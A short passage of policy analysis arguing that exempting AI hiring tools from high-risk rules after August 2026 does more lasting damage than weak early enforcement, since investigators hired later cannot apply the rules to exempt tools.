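The difference would have grown with each new hiring tool sold after August 2026, because the tool would have been subject to the rules and authorities could have examined it once they had staff and powers. Governments can fix weak enforcement in the first year by hiring more investigators later, but those investigators cannot apply the high-risk rules to tools that are exempt.
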